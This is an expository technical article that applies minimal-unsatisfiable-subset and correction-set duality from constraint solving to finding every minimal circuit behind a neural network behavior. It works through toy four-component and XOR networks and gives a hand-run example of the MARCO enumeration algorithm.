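# Finding every minimal set of components behind a model behavior with unsatisfiable-core methods

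## Minimal sufficient sets, correction sets and why each determines the other

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. The result is usually a circuit, a subset of the network's components that a researcher proposes as the source of a particular behavior. A component is any unit that can be kept or removed, such as a neuron, a filter in an image network, an attention head (which moves information from one word to another in a language model), or an edge between two such units. Most methods for finding circuits return one circuit per behavior, although a behavior can have several. Constraint solving, the part of computer science that studies whether a list of requirements can all hold at once, has an exact theory of this situation and programs that list every answer.

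A hypothetical network with four components shows how a search for a single circuit can go wrong. The components feed the output in parallel, and the output is right if components 1 and 2 both work or if 3 and 4 both work. Removing any one component leaves one of these pairs intact, so the output stays right. A researcher who ranks components by how much removing each one damages the output will therefore score all four at zero, the same as a component that has nothing to do with the behavior.

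A greedy search does better. It starts from the whole network, tries to remove each component in turn, and makes the removal permanent if the behavior remains. If it tries the components in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it removes 1 and 2, keeps 3 and 4, and returns {3, 4}. In the opposite order, it returns {1, 2}. Both answers are correct circuits, but each search stops after finding one and doesn't show that the other exists.

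Something similar happens in the language model GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and three attention heads known as name movers help produce that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. They attribute this to eight backup heads that compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added up. They also prove that measurements on single components of the intact network can be identical for a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component, so no score built from those measurements can tell the two apart.

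Compensation of this kind is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which the backup heads restored about 0.7 of the lost effect. The role of these heads is also disputed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that some heads already counteract others in the undamaged model. If so, part of what looks like a second mechanism may be a reduction in this opposition, and finding out whether a group of heads can produce the behavior requires testing that group with the rest removed.

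Evidence that a task can have several circuits also comes from models other than GPT-2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews a range of cases, including the larger Llama-2 7B, where parallel pathways write the answer simultaneously during step-by-step reasoning. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) directly challenges the common assumption that a task has a unique or nearly unique circuit.

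### Removing components and testing what is left

Removing a component from a running network means, in practice, overwriting its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Patching replaces it with the component's output on a different input. For example, patching between the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that deal with the landmark, but not those that register an English sentence about a place, because those do the same thing on both prompts.

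Patching can be done in two directions. In noising, a researcher runs the network on the clean prompt and overwrites some components with values from the altered prompt to see what breaks the behavior. In denoising, the researcher runs the network on the altered prompt and puts clean values back to see what restores it. The two can give very different results. If either of two components is enough for the behavior (an OR gate), noising one of them does nothing, while denoising one restores the behavior. If the behavior needs both (an AND gate), noising one breaks it and denoising one does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that, in general, noising cannot recover complete OR gates and denoising cannot recover complete AND gates. The four-component network above is an OR of two ANDs, so neither method works on it one component at a time. Noising component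 1 has no effect because the other pair still produces the behavior, and denoising it has no effect because its partner is still corrupted.

Testing whole sets of components helps. A behavior test keeps a chosen set, removes everything else, and checks whether the network still shows the behavior. Most behaviors come in degrees, so the test needs a threshold to give a yes-or-no answer. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, tested sets drawn from the 476 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model. They gave every component outside the set its value from another prompt of the same task. The set passed if the model's next-word probabilities stayed close to the original ones, with a divergence less than a fifth of the divergence caused by replacing every component. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*,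 use a stricter test on small image networks. Their test uses a verifier, a program that either proves a property for every input in a region or finds a counterexample.

How components are removed matters as much as the threshold. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling, which substitutes values from other inputs, give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Every definition below therefore assumes one fixed behavior test.

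A set of components is sufficient if it passes the test, and a sufficient set is minimal if it contains no smaller sufficient set. A correction set is a set whose removal from the full network stops the behavior, and it is minimal if it contains no smaller correction set. Hadad and colleagues call correction sets blocking sets. The four-component network has two minimal sufficient sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Stopping its behavior requires removing at least one component from each, so its minimal correction sets are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

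The theory also requires the test to be monotone, which means that adding components to a passing set never makes it fail. Many real tests are not monotone.

### Constraints that cannot all hold

A set of constraints is satisfiable if some assignment of values meets all of them at once, and unsatisfiable if none does. Bendík, Beneš and colleagues (2016), in *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration*, illustrate the main ideas with four constraints on two true-or-false variables, a and b:

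- c1: a is true
- c2: a is false
- c3: b is true
- c4: a is false or b is false

The four constraints cannot all hold together, for two separate reasons. Constraints c1 and c2 contradict each other directly. Constraints c1, c3 and c4 cannot all hold because c1 and c3 make both variables true and c4 forbids that, but any two of the three can hold together. An unsatisfiable set that becomes satisfiable whichever constraint is removed is called a minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS. This example has exactly two, {c1, c2} and {c1, c3, c4}.

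A maximal satisfiable subset, or MSS, is a satisfiable set to which no further constraint can be added without a contradiction. The MSSes here are {c1, c3}, {c1, c4} and {c2, c3, c4}. The constraints left out of an MSS form a minimal correction set, or MCS. Removing all of them makes the remaining constraints satisfiable, but removing only some of them does not. The corresponding MCSes are {c2, c4}, {c2, c3} and {c1}.

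Many problems also contain constraints that cannot be removed. *Improving MCS Enumeration via Caching*, by Previti, Mencía and colleagues, calls these hard and the removable ones soft. An MUS or MCS then contains only soft constraints, and every test includes all the hard ones. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (Belov and Marques-Silva, 2012) points out that if the hard constraints are contradictory on their own, the empty set is an MUS and removing soft constraints cannot restore consistency.

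### From constraints to components

To apply these ideas to a neural network, we need a fixed background and, for each component, one removable constraint. We fix an input, or a region of inputs, on which the network shows the behavior, and write v1, v2 and so on for the components' outputs.

The background requires each v to lie in its allowed range, the output to follow from these values in the usual way, and the output not to show the behavior. The removable constraint for component i requires that component to work as it does in the model. Holding a component means including its constraint, so a component that is not held may take any allowed value.

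Suppose we hold the components in a set S. The background and the constraints for S have a joint solution if the other components can take allowed values that make the behavior fail. If no such values exist, the background and constraints contradict each other. The behavior then persists whatever allowed values the other components take, so S is sufficient under this test. The remaining terms follow from this correspondence between contradiction and sufficiency.

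| Constraint solving | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Fixed background | Components not held may take any allowed value, and the behavior fails |
| Removable constraint i | Component i works as in the model |
| Unsatisfiable subset | Sufficient set |
| Minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) | Minimal sufficient set |
| Minimal correction set (MCS) | Minimal correction set |
| Maximal satisfiable subset (MSS) | A set of working components that still lets the behavior fail, and to which no component can be added without ruling the failure out |

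In the four-component network, each variable v is 1 when its component delivers its signal and 0 when it does not. The background states that the behavior fails, which means at least one of v1 and v2 is 0 and at least one of v3 and v4 is 0. The removable constraints are v1 = 1, v2 = 1, v3 = 1 and v4 = 1. Enforcing v1 = 1 and v2 = 1 makes the first half of the background impossible to satisfy. Enforcing v1 = 1 and v3 = 1 leaves a solution, with v2 and v4 at 0. The MUSes are the constraints for {1, 2} and for {3, 4}, which are the network's minimal sufficient sets.

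The translation is correct under two conditions. First, some allowed values must make the behavior fail. If none do, the background is contradictory by itself and the empty circuit passes the test. Second, each component's allowed range must include the values it takes when it works normally. Otherwise, holding the component would contradict the background for a reason unrelated to the behavior.

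With both conditions in place, the test is monotone, because holding one more component adds a constraint, and an added constraint can only remove solutions. In an ordinary ablation test, adding a component replaces one constraint with another, so a set that passed may fail once enlarged. Zero ablation, for example, requires a component outside the set to be zero, and drops that requirement when the component joins the set. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test over inputs and patched values is monotone under two assumptions: the region that supplies the patched values contains the region of tested inputs, and any two partial patterns of activity from it combine into a pattern the network can also reach. Common patching tests have no such guarantee. When Tsui and colleagues added random components to circuits that had passed on Qwen3-1.7B, 83 percent of the enlarged sets failed.

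### The duality and its proof

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. The duality theorem states that, for a monotone test, the minimal correction sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. A complete list of either kind therefore determines the other. Belov and Marques-Silva trace the theorem to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. They prove it for general logical formulas, and the argument for components is short.

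N is the set of all components, and N ∖ D is the set that remains after removing the components in D. We assume that N passes the behavior test and the empty set fails it.

1. *Every sufficient set hits every correction set.* Suppose that a sufficient set S and a correction set D had no component in common. Then S would lie inside N ∖ D. By monotonicity N ∖ D would pass the test as well. But D is a correction set, so N ∖ D fails.
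2. *Every set that hits all sufficient sets is a correction set.* Let H be such a set. N ∖ H has nothing in common with H, so it cannot be sufficient. Removing H therefore stops the behavior.
3. *Every set that hits all correction sets is sufficient.* Let H be such a set and suppose that it failed the test. Then N ∖ H would be a correction set, since removing it leaves H, and H would miss it.
4. *The same holds for the minimal sets.* Every sufficient set contains a minimal one, so a set that hits all the minimal sufficient sets hits all the sufficient sets. The same goes for correction sets. By steps 1 to 3, then, the correction sets are exactly the hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. Taking the minimal members on each side gives the theorem.

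The argument uses monotonicity only in step 1. Without it, removing D can stop the behavior even though the remaining components still contain a sufficient set.

In the four-component network, a minimal set that hits both {1, 2} and {3, 4} contains one member of each pair, which gives the four correction sets. Conversely, a set that hits all four correction sets but leaves out component 1 must contain both 3 and 4 to hit {1, 3} and {1, 4}. The same is true if it leaves out component 2. So any set that hits all four contains either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, and the minimal ones are the two circuits. The four-constraint example works the same way, since the minimal sets that hit both {c1, c2} and {c1, c3, c4} are {c1}, {c2, c3} and {c2, c4}.

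By the same theorem, a single component is a correction set exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. Removing components one at a time therefore finds only the components that all the circuits share. If a network has two circuits with no components in common, single removals find none.

Under a monotone test, a component belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal correction set; Belov and Marques-Silva derive the equivalent statement for constraints. This fact distinguishes a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. If a component i is in a minimal correction set D, the behavior survives the removal of the rest of D, because D is minimal, but stops once i is removed too. Every component in a minimal sufficient set therefore becomes indispensable after some group of other components is removed. No such group exists for a component that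 belongs to no minimal sufficient set, since any set that passes with it also passes without it. Gong and colleagues use this logic when they remove the name movers and then measure how much more each other head matters. The heads they recover depend on what they remove first, whereas a full list of correction sets covers every choice.

Tsui and colleagues describe a partial remedy for a test that is not monotone. Their modified test accepts a set if the set or any of its subsets passes the original test. The modified test is monotone by construction and has the same minimal sufficient sets, so the duality applies to it. Correction sets must meet a stricter condition, though, because after one is removed, no subset of the remaining components may pass the original test.

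### Minimal and smallest

A smallest sufficient set has the fewest components of any sufficient set. It is always minimal, but a minimal set can be much larger. In the four-constraint example, {c1, c2} and {c1, c3, c4} are both MUSes, each with a different contradiction. Minimal correction sets can also differ in size. According to Previti and colleagues, a smallest MCS consists of the constraints left unsatisfied by an optimal solution to MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, and other MCSes may be bigger.

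Tsui and colleagues give an everyday example. A server goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its mirrored disks fail, or if either disk and the processor fail. The power supply alone is the smallest cause. The two disks together are also a minimal cause, since neither disk alone brings the server down. The power supply and one disk also make a set of two, but it isn't minimal because the server goes down without the disk failing. A technician who knew only the smallest cause would install a second power supply, and the server would still go down if both disks failed. To prevent every outage, the technician has to protect the power supply and two of the other three parts, and needs the full list of minimal causes to work that out.

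Circuit researchers often prefer small circuits because they are easier to read. Penalizing size is a natural way to get them, but it does not produce every minimal sufficient set. Tsui and colleagues tried it on logical formulas with 14 variables and about 18 minimal sufficient sets each, of two to four variables. A standard reinforcement-learning method rewarded only for success proposed sets of 12 variables and found no minimal ones. With a size penalty, nearly everything it proposed was minimal, but it found only 1.3 different sets per formula on average. Their own method, which rewards a proposal for what it adds to the other proposals in the same batch, found 12.1.

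The duality can be used to find a smallest sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under a monotone test, a smallest hitting set of all the correction sets is a smallest sufficient set. Even a few correction sets give a lower bound on its size, because every sufficient set must contain at least one component from each of them. In the four-component network, the correction sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} share no component, so every sufficient set has at least two components.

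Many published circuits are neither smallest nor minimal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test only whether a circuit is sufficient and don't claim to have found the smallest one. A common intermediate standard is that removing any single component makes the circuit insufficient. If the test is monotone, this guarantees minimality. If the circuit contained a smaller sufficient set, one could remove a component outside that set and the rest would still pass. Without monotonicity, a circuit can meet this standard and still not be minimal, because removing two components may leave it sufficient even though removing either one alone does not.

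The circuits that Tsui and colleagues found in Qwen3-1.7B meet the single-removal standard. For three subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, their search returned families of 14, 10 and 8 circuits, with median sizes of 55, 67 and 49 components. The 14 circuits in the first family use 189 different components, of which only 7 appear in every circuit. In the other two families, the circuits share 15 of 230 components and 10 of 136. The search cannot guarantee that these families are complete, and finding more circuits could lower the shared counts but not raise them.

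## A six-node XOR network where the duality breaks down

The duality can fail in both directions when the test is not monotone. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network, small enough to check by hand, to separate several meanings of "minimal". The network also shows what computing hitting sets gives in the non-monotone case.

The network takes two bits, x1 and x2. It combines bits with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. There are six components:

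- v1 = x2
- v2 = x1 and v3 = x1
- v4 = x1 ⊕ x2 and v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Two equal bits cancel under XOR, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is x2.

Removing a component sets it to 0. A set of components passes the behavior test if its XOR equals x2 on all four possible inputs. The set {v1} passes. So does {v2, v4}, because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2.

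Six components form 64 sets, and two conditions pick out the ones that pass. For x1 to cancel, a set must contain an even number of the components v2 to v5. For x2 to survive, it must contain an odd number of v1, v4 and v5. Eight sets drawn from v1 to v5 meet both conditions:

- {v1}
- {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}
- {v1, v2, v3} and {v1, v4, v5}
- {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}

Each of these sets also passes with v6 added, for a total of 16 passing sets. The first five contain no smaller passing set, so they are the network's minimal sufficient sets.

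### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades, from weakest to strongest. The last two are what the previous section called minimal and smallest sufficient sets.

| Grade | What a passing set must satisfy | Sets in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component makes it fail | All 16 passing sets |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component makes it fail | The 8 without v6 |
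| Subset-minimal | Every smaller set inside it fails | The 5 minimal sufficient sets |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing set has fewer components | {v1} |

The set {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal but not subset-minimal. Removing any one component makes it fail, but removing both v2 and v3 leaves {v1}, which passes.

The set {v1, ..., v5} is locally minimal, although Hadad and colleagues present it as quasi-minimal and meeting none of the stricter definitions. Removing v2, for example, leaves v3 with nothing to cancel it, and the output becomes x1 ⊕ x2. The two weakest grades, quasi-minimality and local minimality, differ in this network only because of v6. The full network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v6 has no effect.

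Quasi-minimality is a weak guarantee, but a binary search over a fixed order of components reaches it in a number of tests that grows only logarithmically with the network's size. On the XOR network, taking the components in order, the search first tries removing v1, v2 and v3 together, then v1 alone. Both attempts fail, so it stops after two tests with all six components still in place. Local minimality can take up to n + (n − 1) + ... + 1 tests for n components, because each successful removal may make it worth retrying the others.

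### Why greedy deletion gets stuck

The set {v1} passes, but {v1, v2} outputs x2 ⊕ x1 and fails. Adding v3 makes it pass again, so the test is not monotone. Greedy deletion tries to remove one component at a time. Every attempt to remove one of v1 to v5 fails, regardless of the order, so it removes only v6. It returns {v1, ..., v5}, which is five times larger than necessary. Repeating the pass doesn't help, because that set is already locally minimal.

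Hadad and colleagues prove that this happens in infinitely many networks. Their basic case has three hidden units and an input x between 0 and 1. Two units compute ReLU(x), which equals x on this range, and the third computes x directly. The output is the first unit minus the second plus the third, which equals x. Setting any one unit to zero changes the output to 0 or 2x, so greedy deletion keeps all three, even though the first or the third alone would be enough. Adding more pairs of units that cancel can make the gap arbitrarily large.

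Niels and Iván gave an earlier example in a post on circuit metrics, written during a 2023–24 research program. In their network, a node A performs the task alone, while two other nodes always output −1 and +1 and cancel. Removing just one of the constant nodes ruins the result, so a minimality measure previously used for GPT-2's name-prediction circuit counts all three nodes as a minimal circuit, even though A suffices.

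They also point out that the answer depends on how finely one divides the network. If the two constant nodes form a single component, removing it changes nothing, so the three-node circuit is no longer minimal. Merging nodes also makes the XOR test monotone if v2 and v3 form one component and v4 and v5 form another. Each merged component always outputs 0, so a set passes exactly when it contains v1. But merging also reduces the number of minimal sufficient sets from five to one, because each of the other four contains only one node from each pair.

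Reversals like these also occur outside toy networks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports a prompt on which a 31-edge circuit in GPT-2 small had an error of 0.267, while the error of larger circuits rose to about 80.

### What hitting sets return

Removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full XOR network changes its output, so each is a minimal correction set by itself, and there are no others. A set that hits all five correction sets must contain all five components, so the hitting-set calculation returns only {v1, ..., v5} and misses all five minimal sufficient sets.

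The opposite direction fails too. A set that hits all five minimal sufficient sets must contain v1 and either both v2 and v3 or both v4 and v5. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {v1, v2, v3} and {v1, v4, v5}. Removing either set stops the behavior, but neither is a minimal correction set, since removing v1 alone is enough.

The error comes from the one step in the proof that relies on monotonicity, the claim that every sufficient set shares a component with every correction set. Here {v2, v4} is sufficient and {v1} is a correction set, but the two sets share no component. Removing v1 stops the behavior even though v2 and v4 remain, because v3 and v5 also remain and cancel them.

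This also invalidates the lower bound on circuit size. To find a smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues collect correction sets of one component, then two, and so on. After each round they compute a smallest hitting set and stop if it passes the test. On the XOR network, the first round gives {v1, ..., v5}, which passes, so the procedure would return five components as the smallest circuit when one is enough. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which they prove only for monotone tests, but it shows that a passing hitting set isn't evidence that the theorem applied.

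### Asking whether a set contains a circuit

Tsui and colleagues describe a modified test that repairs the duality. A set passes the modified test if it or any of its subsets passes the original test. In the XOR network, this means a set passes if it contains v1, or if it contains at least one of v2 and v3 and at least one of v4 and v5. Fifty of the 64 sets pass the modified test, compared with 16 for the original.

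The five minimal sufficient sets stay the same, but the correction sets change. Removing v1 alone is no longer a correction, because the sufficient set {v2, v4} remains. The minimal correction sets are now {v1, v2, v3} and {v1, v4, v5}. A set hits both if it contains v1 or one component from each of the pairs {v2, v3} and {v4, v5}. The minimal sets that do this are exactly the five minimal sufficient sets, so the duality holds again.

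Hadad and colleagues use this stricter definition of a blocking set, which requires that no subset of the components left after its removal passes the test. Under this definition, the duality holds for any test. They need monotonicity for a practical reason, since it lets them check a blocking set with a single test of all the remaining components.

Brewka, Thimm and Ulbricht (2017), in *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, prove the general theorem behind this repair. They study logics in which an extra statement can resolve a contradiction. In one of their examples, the rule "conclude a if neither a nor b is established" is contradictory by itself, because applying it removes the reason for applying it. Adding b as a fact stops the rule from applying, which resolves the contradiction. They call a set of statements strongly inconsistent if it stays inconsistent no matter which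 other statements from the knowledge base one adds. The hitting-set duality holds in every logic, monotone or not, when strong inconsistency replaces ordinary inconsistency.

The theorem applies to circuits in two ways. In one, which is the repair above, the statements are the removed components. A removal is inconsistent if it stops the behavior. It is strongly inconsistent if the behavior stays stopped no matter what else is removed, so the remaining components contain no sufficient set.

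In the other, the statements are the components that one keeps, and inconsistency means passing the test, as in the previous section's translation from constraints. A strongly inconsistent set is then one that passes and still passes whatever components one adds back. The XOR network has a single minimal set of this kind, {v1, ..., v5}, which is also the set that the ordinary correction sets produced. The original hitting-set calculation was therefore meaningful, but for circuits that still pass when any other components are added back. Wu and colleagues use a similar idea when they rate a circuit by the worst error at its own size or any larger size.

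### The price of the repair

The new question is harder to answer because each query requires a search. Confirming that {v1, v2, v3} is a correction set requires checking that all eight subsets of {v4, v5, v6} fail, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional component. Showing that a removal is not a correction can be much quicker, since finding one passing subset is enough.

Some of this work can be avoided. The general algorithm of Brewka and colleagues, translated to circuits, starts from the empty set and builds upward. It considers a set only if every set with one component fewer is known to contain no passing set. On the XOR network it runs as follows:

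1. The empty set fails.
2. Of the six single components, {v1} passes and the other five fail.
3. Those five form ten pairs. Four pass, namely {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}.
4. The six failing pairs leave only two sets of three to test, {v2, v3, v6} and {v4, v5, v6}. Both fail, and no set of four qualifies.

The search takes 19 tests instead of 64. Every set it tests that passes is a minimal sufficient set, and the components outside each of the two final triples form a minimal correction set. But the search needs so few tests here because the circuits have only one or two components. In the worst case, the number of tests still grows exponentially. The 476 components of Qwen3-1.7B form about 200 billion sets of five, and its known circuits have far more than five components.

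The worst-case difficulty also depends on the original test. If a short piece of evidence can confirm that a set passes, the repaired question requires only a search for a subset together with its evidence. But a set passes a verifier's test only if the output is right for every input in a region. To establish a correction set, one must then show that for every subset of the remaining components there is an input on which that subset fails. Brewka and colleagues' upper bound for problems of this form is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate. They show that the extra level is unavoidable for one artificial logic, but their proof does not establish whether it is unavoidable for neural networks.

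Constraint-solving tools can help with the search. In *Reasoning About Strong Inconsistency in ASP*, Mencía and Marques-Silva (2020) extended algorithms built for monotone logics to answer set programming, a rule language in which new facts can cancel earlier conclusions. They describe their first experiments as promising.

### Making the test monotone from the start

If the test is monotone, the search is unnecessary and greedy deletion works. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass always returns a minimal sufficient set. A component that the pass fails to remove can't be removed later either, because fewer other components will be present. So no single component of the result can be removed, and under a monotone test that is enough to make the set minimal.

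The repaired XOR test is monotone, so the proof covers it. When greedy deletion tries the components in order from v1 to v6, it now returns {v3, v5}. But each of its six decisions to keep or remove a component requires a search for a passing subset.

Hadad and colleagues' combined test avoids this search. It covers a region of inputs and takes the patched values from a larger region. Their proof that the test is monotone requires the activations reachable from the larger region to be "closed under concatenation". This means that if one input in the larger region gives one group of components certain values, and another input gives a separate group certain values, then some single input in that region produces both sets of values.

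Adding one component c to a passing set shows why. In the larger set, c takes its value from the tested input, while the components still outside the set take theirs from some other input. If a single input could produce all these values together, the test of the smaller set already included them as a patch, so testing the larger set adds no case that the smaller one did not already pass.

The XOR network shows that the condition is essential. Suppose removed components take their values from any of the four inputs instead of being set to 0. The set {v1} still passes, since the other five components cancel on every input. The set {v1, v2} still fails, because v3 now carries x1 from a different input and no longer cancels v2. The same 16 sets pass as before. Closure would require v1 to v5 to take all 32 combinations of values, but the condition fails because the network produces only four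 patterns of activity, one for each input, and v2 and v3 are equal in all of them.

The closure condition is even harder to meet in a network with several layers. The following argument is an analysis of the condition, not a result from Hadad and colleagues. Suppose one component computes a = x and a later one computes b = 2a, with x between 0 and 1. Then a = 0 only when x = 0, and b = 2 only when x = 1, so no input gives both. In general, if the components include a whole layer, the values in that layer determine everything after it. Closure requires that each later component can take any of its values alongside any pattern in the earlier layer, which is possible only if the later component is constant over the region. A test can still be monotone when the condition fails, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

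Requiring closure only within each layer would not easily solve the problem. The proof holds every kept component at its value from the unpatched run, but in a working circuit, a kept component that receives input from a patched one would compute a new value. Fixing every value in a plain layered network would prevent the earlier layers from affecting the test, since the output depends only on the last layer.

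Monotonicity does hold if each removed component can take any value in its own interval, independently of the others. The interval must contain every value the component can compute when the components before it take any values in their intervals, not only the values seen in normal runs. One can build such intervals layer by layer. Adding a component to a passing set then only removes cases from the test, as with the constraints in the previous section. This also works when kept components recompute their values.

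This test is stricter because the intervals allow combinations that the network never produces, such as a = 0 with b = 2 in the example with a and b. In the XOR network, each of v1 to v5 could be 0 or 1 regardless of the others, so leaving any one of them free could flip the output. Only {v1, ..., v5} and the full network pass. The duality holds, with one minimal sufficient set and five single-component correction sets, but none of the five smaller circuits passes.

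## The MARCO solver listing every minimal set of a small circuit

Given a monotone test, greedy deletion finds one minimal sufficient set. To find all of them and detect when none is left, a program must also record the sets whose results are already known. Constraint-solving researchers have written several such programs, many of which use no information about the problem except the test. MARCO, the usual baseline for later ones, is simple enough to run by hand on a four-component circuit.

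### From faulty devices to MARCO

The duality comes from Reiter's 1987 theory about devices that give a wrong output. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts whose failure would explain the output. A conflict is a minimal set of parts that cannot all be working, given that output. In terms of constraints, diagnoses are minimal correction sets and conflicts are MUSes. Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*, also credit de Kleer and Williams, who noted the same duality in 1987. The first programs for listing MUSes went through the subsets one at a time, using rules to skip some.

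In 2005 Bailey and Stuckey used the duality in their Dualize and Advance algorithm (DAA), which keeps a list of the correction sets found so far, computes the minimal hitting sets of that list, and tests each one. If a hitting set passes, it is a minimal sufficient set, because any smaller set inside it misses a known correction set and so fails. If it fails, it leads to a new correction set. DAA's weakness is its memory use, because a partial list can have far more hitting sets than there are minimal sufficient sets.

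CAMUS, which Liffiton and Sakallah described in 2008, works in two phases. It first lists every minimal correction set in order of size, then computes the minimal hitting sets of the complete list. By the duality, these hitting sets are the minimal sufficient sets, so the second phase needs no tests.

A small circuit has four components, A1 to A4, and the behavior requires A1, A2 and at least one of A3 and A4. Removing A1 or A2 alone stops the behavior, but removing A3 or A4 alone does not. The only pair that contains neither A1 nor A2 is {A3, A4}, and removing it also stops the behavior. Every larger removal contains one of the three correction sets {A1}, {A2} and {A3, A4}, so the first phase ends after five tests. Their minimal hitting sets are {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4}.

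The first phase is short here because there are only three correction sets. Suppose instead that a behavior has ten non-overlapping circuits of five components each. A minimal correction set takes one component from each circuit, so there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, of them. CAMUS has to list them all before it outputs any of the ten circuits, so if it reaches its time limit first, it outputs none. A variant that shortens each correction set to a fixed length speeds up the first phase but can miss some MUSes.

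Liffiton and Malik introduced MARCO in *Enumerating Infeasibility* (2013) to avoid this wait. The name stands for "Mapping Regions of Constraint sets" and refers to the explorer Marco Polo. Previti and Marques-Silva published a nearly identical algorithm, eMUS, the same year, and the two groups merged their work in the 2015 paper.

### The map, the seed and the blocking clause

MARCO uses two solvers. One runs the test, which for a circuit is the behavior test. The other is an ordinary solver for true-or-false formulas, and it keeps the record of explored sets. This record, called the map, is a formula with one variable per component. For example, x1 is true exactly when A1 is in the set. Each assignment of values therefore describes one set, and the solutions of the map are the sets whose result is still unknown. The map starts with no clauses, so every set is initially a solution.

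MARCO starts each round with any solution of the map, which gives a set called the seed, and tests it. If the seed passes, MARCO shrinks it by greedy deletion to a minimal sufficient set M. Every set that contains M also passes, so MARCO excludes these sets with a clause requiring at least one component of M to be absent.

If the seed fails, MARCO grows it by trying each missing component in turn and keeping it if the set still fails. The result is a failing set F that would pass if any other component were added, so the components outside F form a minimal correction set. Every subset of F also fails, so MARCO excludes them all with a clause that requires at least one component outside F.

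In pseudocode, adapted from Liffiton and Malik's version for constraints:

```
map = formula with no clauses
while map has a solution:
    seed = the set described by a solution of map
    if seed passes the behavior test:
        M = shrink(seed)
        output M as a minimal sufficient set
        add clause to map: some component of M is absent
    else:
        F = grow(seed)
        output the components outside F as a minimal correction set
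        add clause to map: some component outside F is present

shrink(S):
    for each component c in S:
        if S without c passes: take c out of S
    return S

grow(S):
    for each component c outside S:
        if S with c fails: put c into S
    return S
```

### Four components by hand

The map solver may return any solution, so the seeds below are one possible choice. Some are small sets, which show how growing works.

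In round 1 the seed is the whole circuit, which passes. The solver then shrinks it by trying to remove each component in order. The set fails without A1 and without A2, so both stay. It passes without A3, so A3 goes. It then fails without A4, so A4 stays. The result is {A1, A2, A4}, which took one test of the seed and four during shrinking.

In round 2 the seed is {A3}, which fails. Adding A1 gives {A1, A3}, which also fails, so A1 stays in. Adding A2 gives {A1, A2, A3}, which passes, so A2 comes out. Adding A4 gives {A1, A3, A4}, which fails, so A4 stays in. Only A2 is left out, so {A2} is a minimal correction set.

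| Round | Seed | Seed passes? | Output | Clause added to the map | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A1, A2, A3, A4} | Yes | Minimal sufficient set {A1, A2, A4} | not x1, or not x2, or not x4 | 5 |
| 2 | {A3} | No | Correction set {A2} | x2 | 4 |
| 3 | {A2, A3} | No | Correction set {A1} | x1 | 3 |
| 4 | {A1, A2} | No | Correction set {A3, A4} | x3 or x4 | 3 |
| 5 | {A1, A2, A3} | Yes | Minimal sufficient set {A1, A2, A3} | not x1, or not x2, or not x3 | 4 |

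After round 5 the map has no solution. Two of its clauses make x1 and x2 true. The clause from round 1 then makes x4 false, and the clause from round 5 makes x3 false. But the clause from round 4 requires x3 or x4 to be true.

This contradiction proves that the list is complete. If the list lacked some minimal sufficient set M, no clause would exclude M, so M would still be a solution of the map. A clause from a listed minimal sufficient set excludes only that set and the sets that contain it, and M contains no other sufficient set. A clause from a failing set excludes only that set and its subsets, which all fail, so it can't exclude M, which passes. The same reasoning, with passing and failing exchanged, shows that no correction set is missing.

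### How many tests it takes

The run above used 19 tests, three more than testing all 16 subsets would take. Better seeds reduce the number of tests. Liffiton and colleagues recommend seeds that are as large as possible, meaning that the map already excludes every larger set containing them. Such a seed is more likely to pass. If it fails, it doesn't need growing, because every larger set containing it must pass. If one of those sets were known to fail, the map would have excluded the seed too.

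With this rule, the five seeds can be the whole circuit, {A1, A2, A3}, {A2, A3, A4}, {A1, A3, A4} and {A1, A2}. The first two pass and take five and four tests respectively, including the tests used to shrink them. The other three fail and take one test each, for a total of 12 tests.

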